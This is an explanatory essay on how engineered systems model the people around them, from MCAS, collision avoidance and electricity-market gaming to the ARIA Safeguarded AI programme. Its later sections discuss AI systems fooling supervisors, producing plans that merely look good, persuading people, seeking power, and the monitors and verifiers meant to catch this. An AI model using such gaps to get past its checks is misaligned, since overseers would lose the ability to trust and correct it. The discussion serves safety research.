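Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reviews that work and lists four of the assumptions behind it: pilots would easily recognize the unwanted movement and counter it with the normal controls; doing so would take no exceptional skill or strength; they would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls; and they would follow the procedure they had memorized. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed such assumptions, and Boeing relied on them to classify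 the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The classification determines which safety requirements the design must meet.

Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator, where it moved the stabilizer as MCAS would. It didn't simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. On the real flights, the crews had to deal with the stabilizer while the same faulty sensor also activated the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

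Three crews met this combination, including the one that flew the Lion Air aircraft on the flight before its crash. Their responses differed, and none matched Boeing's assumptions. The earlier Lion Air crew eventually cut off the electric trim and landed. On that aircraft's final flight, the automatic trim pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The Ethiopian crew appear to have cut off the trim while the aircraft was still badly out of balance and switched it back on shortly before the crash.

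The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how multiple alerts affect pilots. It asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and to develop sound methods for testing assumptions about pilots. In 2002, a joint FAA and industry study had found that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB stressed that it had not analysed the accident pilots' own actions, which it left to the investigations still under way.

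The pilots were meant to be a layer of protection, like the operator in a chemical plant, but this layer wasn't independent of the failure. The sensor that triggered MCAS also produced the alerts that made the problem hard to diagnose.

MCAS followed a simple rule and did not optimize anything. Boeing made the assumption about pilots in its analysis, and nothing in the aircraft was optimizing for human approval. The accidents are evidence that models of human behaviour can be unreliable, but they have no bearing on the audit argument.

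### Pilots who may take five seconds or fifteen

Collision avoidance systems give pilots orders, so designers have to predict whether pilots will follow them. After mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986, the United States required large aircraft to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), TCAS first predicts whether climbing or descending would take the aircraft further from the other one, then picks the mildest order in that direction that it predicts will give enough separation. Both predictions assume that the pilot responds after exactly five seconds and then accelerates steadily.

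Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height and will pass each other in 20 seconds. One pilot gets an order to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, waits five seconds, and then accelerates upwards at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. The aircraft pass about 336 feet apart vertically. Each extra second of delay reduces that by 25 feet, so a pilot who waits 15 seconds passes about 86 feet away. Air safety analysts usually count a pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally as a *near mid-air collision*.

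Pilots often don't respond to TCAS orders as its designers assumed. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) cites a study of the Boston area in which pilots followed only 13% of orders as promptly and as steeply as assumed. In interviews, pilots said they weigh the danger of the other aircraft against how drastic the manoeuvre is, and that frequent false alarms affect that judgement. Not all of the other 87% of orders led to danger, since TCAS often warns about aircraft that would have missed each other anyway. Katz and colleagues report an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a collision by a factor of about eight when one of the two aircraft carries it.

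The FAA developed a successor to TCAS, ACAS X, which can allow for pilots who respond late. Engineers had written the TCAS rules by hand and found it hard to predict how even a small change would affect safety and false alarms. For ACAS X, they instead wrote a probabilistic model of encounters and a list of penalties, and a computer used these to work out the best instruction for each situation in advance.

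The method is called a *Markov decision process*. The state $s$ includes the difference in height, both vertical speeds, the time until the aircraft pass, and the current order. The action $a$ is an order or silence. The model gives a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for each possible next state, and a cost $c(s,a)$ for the present step. Starting from the moment when the aircraft pass and working backwards, the solver computes the lowest expected cost from each state:

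$$J(s)=\min_a\Big\{c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,J(s')\Big\}$$

Reachability analysis works backwards in a similar way but guards against the worst case, while this equation minimizes an average.

Suppose a pilot who hasn't yet responded has a one in six chance each second of starting to respond. The average delay is still five seconds, but 6.5% of pilots take 15 seconds or more. In the encounter above, there is no danger if the pilot responds after the fixed delay that TCAS assumes, but with the random delay there is a 6.5% chance of a near mid-air collision. Giving the order five seconds earlier reduces this to 2.6%, and ten seconds earlier to 1.0%.

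But earlier orders also cause more false alarms, because some of the aircraft would have turned away by themselves. People have to decide how many false alarms are acceptable. If the penalty for an order is one hundredth of the penalty for a collision, the solver gives an order only when it cuts the probability of a collision by more than one percentage point. The penalty for an order reflects how false alarms affect pilots' attention and trust, but like the comfort weights in the Swiss house, it is a fixed number and hardly counts as an evaluator model.

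In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) tested prototypes of ACAS X in simulated encounters, using a search algorithm to find the most likely sequences of events that ended in a near mid-air collision. They looked for likely failures because some failure is almost always possible. An oncoming car, for example, could swerve at the last moment. In other tests, they searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS didn't. They reported the results to the ACAS X developers.

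Other researchers tried to prove ACAS X safe. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) explains that nobody could check the whole system directly because its main table divides the possible encounters into 29,212,664 regions, which leads to at least half a trillion cases. Without using the table, researchers therefore proved when an order is safe, and could then compare the table with that result. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) points out that such a proof depends on assumptions about people, including the pilot's reaction time. In the example above, the order to climb is safe if the pilot always responds within 14 seconds.

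In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues made this comparison and found counterexamples in which a prototype gave an order that their theorem did not show to be safe. Some disagreement is expected, because minimizing average cost can mean accepting a small risk to avoid many false alarms, while the proof has to cover every response that its assumptions allow. In the 2021 work, the two pilots also decide independently, since neither can see what the other is about to do.

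### A limit on how hard the car ahead can brake

Designers can use a set of possible behaviours instead of a probability distribution, assuming that people may do anything within certain limits. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua took this approach at Mobileye, a driving technology company, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted a standard that every self-driving car would have to meet, and called it *responsibility-sensitive safety*.

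One of its rules sets the distance a car must keep from the car ahead. In the worst case, the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, and the car behind keeps accelerating until it responds and then brakes only moderately. The safe distance is

$$d=v_r\rho+\tfrac12a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, $a$ is the rear car's acceleration during that time, $b_r$ is how hard it then brakes, and $b_f$ is the hardest that the front car can brake.

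Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The rear car takes one second to respond and accelerates at 2 m/s² during that second, so it covers 21 metres and reaches 22 m/s. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs another 60.5 metres to stop, for a total of 81.5 metres. The front car, braking at no more than 8 m/s², needs at least 25 metres. The safe distance is the difference, 56.5 metres.

Without a limit on the front car's braking, the designer would have to assume that it could stop instantly, and the distance would be 81.5 metres. If all cars were 4.5 metres long and kept these distances, a lane could carry about 1,180 cars an hour with the limit and 840 without it, so the assumption about other drivers raises the lane's capacity by about 40%.

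The proof no longer applies if the front car brakes harder than the assumed maximum of 8 m/s². At 10 m/s², the front car would stop in 20 metres, and a rear car that had kept the 56.5-metre distance could hit it at about 6 m/s. If the front car hit an obstacle and stopped instantly, the rear car could hit it at 14 m/s. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof of the distance rule, which confirms the reasoning but can't confirm the assumption about braking.

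According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), the guarantee is that there would be no accidents if every car followed the rules. Since some people drive recklessly, *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) describes a weaker guarantee, that a car following the rules won't be to blame for an accident. It also warns that reaction delays complicate the definition of blame, because the dangerous moment may come at different times for the two cars.

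The rules define blame with distances and speeds, so they give a machine designed to avoid blame no model of what would persuade a police officer or a jury. A planner could exploit a gap in the definition, as the robots in the maze did, but it couldn't predict which excuses people would accept. Some proposals for safe AI would also describe people by what they might do, without assigning probabilities, as the next section explains.

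### A forecast that makes itself come true

The models so far may get people's reactions wrong, and some airlines have used models that leave those reactions out. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) studies an airline that keeps updating a wrong model of its customers with sales figures. The airline's full-fare sales and revenue can then fall from one flight to the next.

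Airlines hold back some seats for people who book late and pay full fare. Under Littlewood's rule, a standard method, an airline holds back another seat as long as the chance of selling it at full fare, multiplied by that fare, is more than the discount fare. If the discount fare is half the full fare, the airline should hold back seats until the chance of selling the last one at full fare falls to 50%. The rule assumes that full-fare demand doesn't depend on how many discount seats are on sale.

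Suppose each flight has 100 seats, a full fare of $400 and a discount fare of $200, and 90 customers want to fly. All of them would pay $400 if necessary, but they buy a discount ticket if one is left. The airline holds back 60 seats for full fare on the first flight. On each later flight, it holds back as many seats as it sold at full fare on the previous one.

| Flight | Seats held for full fare | Discount tickets sold | Full-fare tickets sold | Revenue |
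|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 50 | $28,000 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 40 | $26,000 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 30 | $24,000 |
| 4 | 30 | 70 | 20 | $22,000 |

By the sixth flight, nobody pays full fare and revenue is down to $18,000. Without any discount tickets, the airline could have earned $36,000. Each forecast looks reasonable because demand for full-fare tickets seems to be falling, but the airline is causing that fall by selling more cheap tickets.

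In an earlier conference paper with the same title, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) simulate a more realistic case. About 50 customers will buy only a discount ticket, 50 will buy only a full-fare ticket, and 50 prefer the discount but would pay full fare. The discount fare is 70% of the full fare. On a 100-seat flight, the airline does best if it holds back 95 seats for full-fare customers, but its incorrect model gives 70. If exactly 50 customers of each kind turned up, holding back 70 seats would bring in 91 times the full fare, compared with 98.5 for the best policy. Once the airline starts using its sales to update the number of seats it holds back, that number eventually falls to zero, and revenue falls to about 70 times the full fare. Kleywegt and colleagues note that some practitioners already knew about this effect.

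Frequent measurements made up for a poor model in the overheating reactor, but they make the airline's problem worse, because the airline measures sales that its own policy has changed and treats them as facts about its customers. A better forecasting method can't fix this if it estimates the same incorrect model. The airline needs a model in which customers' choices depend on the tickets on offer.

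### Traders who learned to predict the software

Customers who buy the cheapest ticket aren't trying to mislead the airline's software, but traders at a JP Morgan subsidiary studied how the software in California's electricity market chose power plants, then wrote bids to exploit it. The market operator runs a daily auction to decide which plants will generate power the next day. Each plant submits its prices, and the software looks for a cheap combination that meets demand and respects physical limits, such as how fast a plant can reduce its output.

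The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes 12 bidding strategies that the subsidiary used in California and the Midwest between 2010 and 2012. The subsidiary controlled several old gas plants that usually cost more to run than their power was worth, so it had to make them appear cheap in the software and then get paid a high price.

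The first strategy priced a plant's minimum output differently from the rest. The subsidiary asked for about $90 per megawatt-hour for the minimum output of one plant, twice its estimated cost and far above the usual market price of $30 to $35. For everything above the minimum, it bid −$30, offering to pay the market to take the power. If the plant could generate 220 megawatt-hours in an hour, with a minimum of 91, the average price at full output would be about $20 per megawatt-hour. The plant therefore looked cheap, and the software selected it.

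The next day, the subsidiary bid slightly above the market price, and the operator usually told the plant to run at its minimum. The market's rules still required the operator to pay at least the plant's own price for that output. These top-up payments were meant to protect generators from losing money when the operator needed them. On September 22, 2010, one plant earned $71,962 at market prices and spent $106,567 on fuel and other running costs. A top-up payment of $159,987 turned the loss into a profit of $125,382.

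Another strategy exploited the software's one-day horizon. The subsidiary bid its plants at −$30 for the last hours of one day, so the software scheduled them to run hard until midnight. The subsidiary then asked for $999 per megawatt-hour for the first two hours of the next day. The plants couldn't shut down instantly, so the software had to buy their power while they slowed down. For every 100 megawatt-hours, the market paid $99,900 for power worth about $1,200.

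A predictive controller with too short a horizon fails in a similar way when it moves a plant to a state that leads to poor performance later. Engineers fix that with a terminal cost. In the electricity market, a terminal cost based on the plant's usual prices would have failed, because the subsidiary could change its price after the software's decision was binding. The market needed a rule that limited what the subsidiary could charge in those hours.

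Market operators asked for five rule changes in response to the subsidiary's bids, and FERC approved them all. But the subsidiary began 10 of its 12 strategies while FERC was already investigating. FERC's ban on manipulation is general because, it argued, no list of forbidden tactics could be complete. In the Midwest, a person stopped one strategy by overriding the software. The strategy would have earned about $2.5 million from $123,000 worth of gas.

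In 2013 the subsidiary agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and give up $125 million in alleged profits. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules.

This case bears on the audit argument with the roles reversed, since the software evaluated the bids and the traders searched for ones it would accept. According to FERC's enforcement staff, the subsidiary tested bids and studied the results until it could usually predict which ones the software would accept. The accepted bids "falsely appeared economic" to the software, so its acceptance was no longer good evidence that a plant was cheap. The parallel is imperfect because the software followed fixed rules and couldn't become suspicious. The market's human monitors did become suspicious, and the California operator proposed a rule to block the first strategy about six months after it began.

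### Working out an objective from people's decisions

Evaluator models are much rarer in these fields, though one method, inverse optimization, can produce them. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) defines it as the reverse of ordinary optimization, in which one starts with some decisions and finds an objective or constraints that would make them optimal, or nearly so.

In the paint factory example from an earlier section, the manager chooses 3 tonnes of exterior paint and 1 of interior, and an observer who knows the constraints wants to know what she values. That plan is optimal if she values a tonne of interior paint anywhere between zero and three times as much as a tonne of exterior, so the observer can't tell whether she cares a lot about interior paint or not at all.

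We can learn more about how the manager values the two paints from a second decision under different constraints. Suppose the factory gets a seventh kilogram of pigment and can now make 2.5 tonnes of exterior paint and 1.5 of interior. If she switches to that plan, she must value interior paint at least as much as exterior, and if she keeps the old plan, she must value it no more than exterior.

For linear programs, this search is often another linear program. An objective fits a decision if there are multipliers that certify the decision as optimal, so the solver finds the objective and the multipliers together. When several objectives fit, the researcher needs another way to choose, such as taking the one closest to an earlier estimate. Real decisions are also inconsistent, so most applications use an objective that makes the decisions only nearly optimal.

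No amount of data completely removes the ambiguity. An objective of zero everywhere makes every decision optimal, so researchers have to exclude it. Chan and colleagues describe the same difficulty in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which estimates what someone is trying to achieve from a sequence of actions. Stuart Russell helped develop this method, and it is one way to build the machines he proposes, which learn what people want from what they do.

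Inverse optimization doesn't always produce an evaluator model. Some planners use it to set road tolls to steer lorries carrying dangerous cargo away from crowded areas. They already know how the haulage companies choose their routes, and they work backwards from that to the tolls. The companies are part of the plant, so the model of their route choices is a behaviour model. It could help the planners influence the companies, but it wouldn't help a bad toll scheme pass inspection.

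In radiotherapy, the people whose decisions provide the data also judge the result. *Trade-off preservation in inverse multi-objective convex optimization* (2017) uses past prostate cancer treatments to find the weights that would approximately reproduce them. *Inverse Optimization* (2015) discusses work that learns weights from plans doctors had approved and predicts suitable weights for new patients, which could replace much of the trial and error planners usually use to set them. Weights learned in these ways contain evidence of what people accepted, unlike the weights in a refinery controller.

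The fitted weights are therefore a small evaluator model, and the audit argument partly applies to them. Suppose doctors at a hospital have always accepted slightly too much radiation to the bladder. The weights will reproduce that habit, and doctors who share it will approve the new plans. Their approval shows that the plans match past practice, but gives little evidence that past practice was right. The danger is limited because the solver can only trade one dose against another, and anyone can read the weights. A study of patients' side effects could also reveal the error, since it doesn't depend on the doctors' opinions.

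### An engineer's 49 choices

*Preference-based MPC calibration* (Zhu, Bemporad and Piga, 2020) comes closer to the situation in the audit argument. Its aim is to tune a predictive controller without a formula for good performance. An engineer often can't write such a formula, but can look at two test runs and say which is better.

Their algorithm starts with 10 random settings and tests each in simulation. The engineer compares the results two at a time. The algorithm then fits a score $\hat J(\theta)$ to her answers, where $\theta$ stands for the controller's settings and a lower score is better. If she preferred the first of two settings, the score must satisfy

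$$\hat J(\theta_1)\le\hat J(\theta_2)-\sigma+\varepsilon,$$

where $\sigma$ is a small margin and $\varepsilon$ allows for inconsistent answers, at a penalty. To choose the next settings, the algorithm minimizes

$$\frac{\hat J(\theta)}{\Delta\hat J}-\delta\,z(\theta).$$

The first term, scaled by the range of scores so far, favours settings that the engineer will probably like. In the second term, $z$ is larger for settings unlike any already tested, and $\delta$ determines how much the algorithm explores. The engineer compares each new result with the best one so far, and the algorithm updates the score.

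The first test was a simulated chemical reactor. The controller had to reduce the concentration of a chemical from 8.56 to 2 units within two days without wasting energy on cooling. After 50 simulations and 49 comparisons, the algorithm chose a time step, a horizon and a weight on changes in the cooling. The controller performed about as well as one the researchers tuned automatically with an explicit formula. But they had needed several attempts to write that formula, and had relied on the engineer's preferences.

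The second test was a simulated car that had to stay in its lane and overtake a slower vehicle. The algorithm tuned five settings, again with 49 comparisons, and produced a satisfactory controller. This time the researchers needed the comparisons because they had tried and failed to find a suitable formula. The evidence is still thin, because both tests were simulations and the paper's first author acted as the engineer.

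The score is an evaluator model, and the algorithm uses it to find settings that the engineer will prefer. Her final approval is therefore weaker evidence than if someone had tuned the controller without her. Each driving test lasted 15 seconds, with the other vehicle moving at a constant 40 km/h. A controller that overtook smoothly in this test would win the comparison even if it became unstable after 20 seconds or reacted badly when the other vehicle braked.

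The risk is small, as it was with the heating system that asked an occupant for one answer a day, because the algorithm can adjust only five settings and can't change how the graphs are drawn. The engineer can also recover much of the lost evidence by testing the finished controller on situations not used in the tuning.

In a later version, *C-GLISp* (2021), the engineer also reports whether each result is feasible and whether it is satisfactory. Comparisons alone don't provide this information, because she may prefer one controller to another and still be unwilling to use either.

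## How guaranteed-safe AI divides the work

In the simulated driving test, an engineer judged every controller, and the tuning algorithm learned to predict her judgement. Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI instead want people to decide what counts as safe and whether a mathematical description of the world is good enough. A program would then check that an AI system meets that safety standard in the world as described.

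### Three components and their levels

Dalrymple and colleagues require more of a guaranteed-safe AI system than a world model, a specification and a verifier. The specification must express how much risk society accepts, which people should ideally decide by collective deliberation. The world model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and should err on the side of caution where feasible.

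A world model is necessary because harm happens outside the computer. Without one, a verifier can prove that a heating controller never requests more than 5 kilowatts, but it needs a model of the house to prove that the house stays above 18 °C.

Many designs could meet these conditions, so Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The levels for one component don't correspond to those for another.

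| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges rate the system's safety | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Plain-language rules that a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
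| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Randomized tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Logical formula, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, using the system's internal states |
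| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | That sampling, aimed first at likely failures |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what a finite run has missed |
| 9 | | | Proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

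According to Dalrymple and colleagues, strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The older practice reaches that level only in some cases. The sum that certified the paint factory's plan would count as level 10, since anyone can read it. Most refinery controllers would count as level 1 or 2, because engineers relied on simulations and plant tests. The thousands of installations in Qin and Badgwell's survey therefore had weaker verification than guaranteed-safe AI calls for.

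Dalrymple and colleagues expect world models that engineers write by hand, as they do for aircraft controllers, to reach level 4 or 5. That seems generous, because the reactor's coefficient of 1.5 was the kind of number an engineer writes by hand, and the safety proof was useless when the true value was 1.6.

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI note that controller designers routinely write safety specifications, such as limits on the probability that a robot collides with something and guarantees that a drone stays within a safe region. But Maoz and Ringert found that engineers also routinely get specifications wrong.

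The paper warns that specifications get harder to write as systems become more general. For example, a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would require a very detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world. The designer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but checking this requires a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs. A simpler stand-in for harm might work in ordinary conversations but fail once a system optimizes against it.

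### From a drafted model to a running controller

The £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build guaranteed-safe AI systems. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024), the programme's first director, described a procedure he called a *gatekeeper*. It uses frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, for most of the work.

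Suppose a grid company wants an AI system to decide when thousands of batteries charge and discharge. Several copies of a frontier model, each with different extra training, write the first drafts. One helps the people affected discuss risks and benefits, then turns the outcome into formal safety conditions. Others build a mathematical model of the grid from scientific papers, measurements and conversations with experts. Every draft goes into a version-control system, like those programmers use for code, and people review each change.

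Another copy then learns by trial and error to run the batteries. A proof-search system tries to prove that this controller meets the safety conditions from every starting situation in the model. If it finds a situation in which the controller fails, that situation can go back into the training. If it finds a proof, it writes a certificate, which a small program checks line by line. The company deploys the controller only if the certificate passes and the people responsible decide that the benefits exceed the risks.

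Much of this comes from the engineering described in earlier sections. Dalrymple's list of certificates that might be useful includes barrier certificates, which are closely related to control barrier functions, and the logs that Cheung and colleagues designed for integer programs. The guarantee then depends on the checker, so Dalrymple wants a formal proof that the checker works correctly.

After deployment, software compares incoming data with the world model and raises an alarm when they disagree. A backup controller takes over if an action fails its check or if the check runs out of time. Dalrymple refers to the black-box version of Simplex for this backup.

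Dalrymple would limit the drafting models to roughly human ability, while the controller could be far more capable than any person. This arrangement makes sense only if people can understand a world model and a specification more easily than a plan. He argues that they can, because scientific principles and requirements are usually much simpler than engineering blueprints. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar comparison with chess, whose rules are much simpler than a program that plays it well.

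In a later revision of the thesis, Dalrymple aimed for world models at levels 2 to 4 and verifiers at levels 7 to 9. He had originally wanted proven limits on the probability of failure, but in the revision he also accepted estimates that would become correct if the computer ran forever, provided that the method searches for worst cases. Such an estimate may be very good, but nobody can say how far off it is when the computer stops. It also falls one level short of what Dalrymple and colleagues say strong guarantees require.

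### A limit of one in 10,000

Dalrymple gives one sample specification. In slightly simpler notation, it reads

$$P_\omega\Big(\text{for some person } v:\;\text{Harmed}(v,\text{AI},\omega)\;\text{and not}\;\text{Harmed}(v,\text{nothing},\omega)\Big)<10^{-4}.$$

Here $\omega$ stands for everything the world model leaves to chance, such as the weather and equipment failures. For each possible $\omega$, the verifier compares what happens when the AI system acts with what happens when it does nothing. Cases in which the AI harms somebody who would otherwise have been unharmed must make up less than one in 10,000 of the total.

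Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody comes to harm in 300 of a million simulated runs when the AI does nothing, and in 250 when it acts. If 120 of those 250 runs include a victim who would have been fine had the AI done nothing, the probability in the formula is 0.00012, and the system fails. The formula doesn't offset these harms against the people the AI saved. Doctors and engineers often accept a different trade-off, so people reviewing the specification need to notice that this is a moral choice.

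The formula also contains other choices. A run in which one person breaks an arm counts the same as a run in which a million people die, because the only criterion is whether anyone is harmed. A designer who worries about catastrophes would need a separate and much lower limit for them. The formula also doesn't require any useful work. An AI that never acts satisfies it, because its probability of causing harm is zero, so the task has to appear in another part of the specification.

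Whether an AI meets the specification also depends on the baseline it is compared with. In the reactor example, $x_{\text{next}}=1.5x+u$ and the vessel fails above 3. With no heating or cooling, a reactor at 1.0 goes to 1.5, 2.25 and 3.38. If "doing nothing" means an input of zero, everyone near the vessel is harmed in the baseline case, so an AI that lets the vessel burst in the same way still meets the specification. Using the existing controller as the baseline would fix this. Dalrymple offered the formula only as an illustration, and a real specification would need many more conditions. However, a verifier would prove that an AI meets this flawed specification as readily as it would for a better one.

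He recognized that a method for satisfying any specification could enforce one that the people affected had little part in writing. ARIA therefore funded six teams, from fields including law, economics and philosophy, to work on how people should deliberate about specifications and combine their preferences about safety.

### Where the people are

People appear first in the world model, as part of the plant. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to understand, and note that such a model would itself amount to a general AI system. They suggest listing the actions each person might take, without assigning them probabilities. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for every action listed. Mobileye's limit on how hard the car ahead can brake works the same way.

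In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), Dalrymple had already given another reason to model people vaguely. He wanted to penalize plans that push the world away from the course it would have taken without powerful AI. But such a penalty could reward an AI for controlling people so that they behave exactly as forecast. His remedy is a world model with a high degree of *Knightian uncertainty* (uncertainty without probabilities) about human decisions, so that the AI can't count on any particular reaction to what it does.

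Suppose an electricity grid can carry 100 megawatts, and tonight people will use 20 for heating and 90 for everything else. A detailed behaviour model predicts that a frightening message about blackouts would make 90% of households turn off their heating. That would cut demand from 110 megawatts to 92, so sending the message would help a solver using this model meet the limit. In a model where households may respond to or ignore any message, the worst case is still 110 megawatts. The message therefore doesn't help prove that demand will stay within the limit, and the solver has to find 10 megawatts elsewhere, perhaps from batteries. The company pays for those batteries even though most people would have been willing to help.

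One item on Dalrymple's list is AI systems that fool their supervisors. He would use people's reactions to simulated outcomes only to discover safety conditions that somebody forgot to write down. The system that searches for plans would not optimize for those reactions, so it would lack the usual incentive to produce plans that merely look good. Kumar and Garrabrant make a similar argument about audits.

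Dalrymple would also limit how hard the system pursues its task. An AI that maximizes its chance of success can nearly always improve that chance a little by gaining more power. He would therefore give each plan a time limit and add a cap that a refinery optimizer lacks, so that the score stops rising once the probability of success reaches some reasonable level, such as 98%.

### The objection about persuasion

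One reader commenting on the list described a catastrophe that seems especially hard to specify, in which AI systems flood people with propaganda so effective that everyone becomes "effectively insane". Good arguments also change people's minds, so a specification that forbids only bad ones would have to say which arguments are wrong. That seems to require a complete account of human values or of sound reasoning.

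Dalrymple replied that the only argument people would accept from a superintelligent system is a proof that a proposed controller meets the specification in the world model. The proof would not cover what people ought to value, which they would settle earlier, while writing the specification, with help from AI systems no smarter than themselves. The uncertainty about human behaviour would also steer the search away from propaganda. He conceded that somebody could deliberately replace the vague model of people with a detailed one of how nervous systems respond to language, and that the resulting controller might try to persuade people once it was running. He classed this as misuse, for which he proposes worldwide limits on computing power, with monitoring.

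The reader then asked how Dalrymple would measure a plan's divergence from the normal course of events. Any useful action has side effects that spread unpredictably, so the system has to permit these effects while still ruling out propaganda. Another commenter suggested that giving plans short time limits leaves less incentive to change anybody's values, but admitted that this didn't directly answer the question.

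The reply is convincing about the proof, because persuasion has no effect on a proof checker, but it is less convincing about the controller. The set of human reactions in the world model has to include what people might do after hearing the controller's messages. If the set includes nearly everything, such as people starting a war, few useful plans will pass verification. If it is narrower, a message might lead people to react in ways the set leaves out, and the proof would no longer apply, just as Mobileye's proof stops applying when the car ahead brakes harder than the proof assumes. A controller that sends no messages, like one that only charges batteries, largely avoids this problem.

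### Evaluator models that remain

Dalrymple's procedure still relies on people to review and approve the drafts. The frontier models that write those drafts have learned from vast amounts of human writing, and usually from human ratings as well, so they likely contain a great deal of information about what reviewers find convincing. The audit argument therefore applies to the drafts. A reviewer's approval of an AI-written grid model is weaker evidence than approval of a model that a simple program fitted to measurements. It helps that the drafting models' ability is limited and that experts can test a grid model against data. A specification is harder to test, because no measurement can show that it leaves out something people care about.

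One of Dalrymple's earlier ideas would use an evaluator model to help auditors find flaws in a specification. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a draft he published under his nickname, davidad, includes AI systems that help people express their wishes formally. Some of these systems would use a model of human disapproval to search for outcomes that satisfy the current specification but that people would strongly disapprove of. Applied to Dantzig's diet, such a system might have shown him the 200 bouillon cubes before he tried to drink any. How well this works depends on whether the system reports the worst flaws it finds.

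Dalrymple and colleagues are also more permissive about evaluator models than Dalrymple's list is. They consider defining harm by how a group of wise people would judge an outcome. In their self-driving example, the world model includes people's preferences and objectives. They also discuss having the AI learn what a person wants by interacting with them, much as Russell proposes. A guaranteed-safe system can therefore contain a detailed model of the people who judge it.

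The proof-search system has the least need for one. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a version that would train only on mathematics and computer science and act only by adding to a library of formal facts. It would have little information about the outside world, which limits what it could do to gain power. ARIA planned to adapt frontier models for this job. Those models do have information about people, but that matters less here because their proofs go to a checker.

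### When the world model is wrong

All these guarantees hold relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for what this means in practice. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a guarantee that covers $n$ steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

If a controller has a 0.1% chance of error at each step, and errors are independent, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. A controller that acts every 15 minutes, like the one in the Swiss house, takes 1,000 steps in about ten and a half days.

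A strict specification requires a very accurate model. Keeping the chance of a model error within the sample specification's limit, below one in 10,000 over 1,000 steps, requires a model that is wrong no more than about once in ten million steps. Few engineers could show that a model of a physical plant is this accurate, let alone a model that includes people.

The 37% is only a lower limit, because a wrong model may not cause harm. The formula leaves out feedback, which can make up for the model's error, as it did with the open window in the Swiss house. The formula also treats the model as either right or wrong, but a model that allows for a range of coefficients, as in the robust methods described earlier, is wrong less often.

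Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the guarantee cover a shorter period, after which the system must pass verification again or shut down. The same error rate gives 99% over ten steps, but the figure falls back to 37% over a hundred consecutive periods unless somebody uses the pauses to find errors and correct the model. Shorter periods mainly make the proofs easier and give people more chances to step in.

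The run-time monitor is meant to catch errors sooner, and the backup then takes over. The backup has its own world model, which in the self-driving example makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings and supports fewer safety rules. This helps if the main model fails because of something the backup's model allows for. If both models leave out the same thing, the monitor may detect a problem, but nobody has a proof that the backup can deal with it.

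Some critics think the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They add that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, that would show that accurate models are possible.

### The problems ARIA chose

Dalrymple set out seven criteria for the first applications. Experts should already understand the problem in principle and be able to measure what matters. The outcome shouldn't depend too heavily on tiny differences in starting conditions. A working predictor or controller should exist for researchers to compare the new system with. The problem should come in a range of sizes, from almost trivial to beyond present methods. The other criteria were a lack of trust that holds back automation today, a way to deal with biased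 data, and potential benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

These are sensible criteria for a demonstration, and they describe the conditions in which control engineering already does well. A success on the electricity grid would show that AI can extend that practice to larger problems. It would be much weaker evidence that AI can handle tasks nobody understands well, where people may most want help from a very capable AI. Dalrymple's longer list of possible applications included some less clearly defined ones, such as epidemics and research planning.

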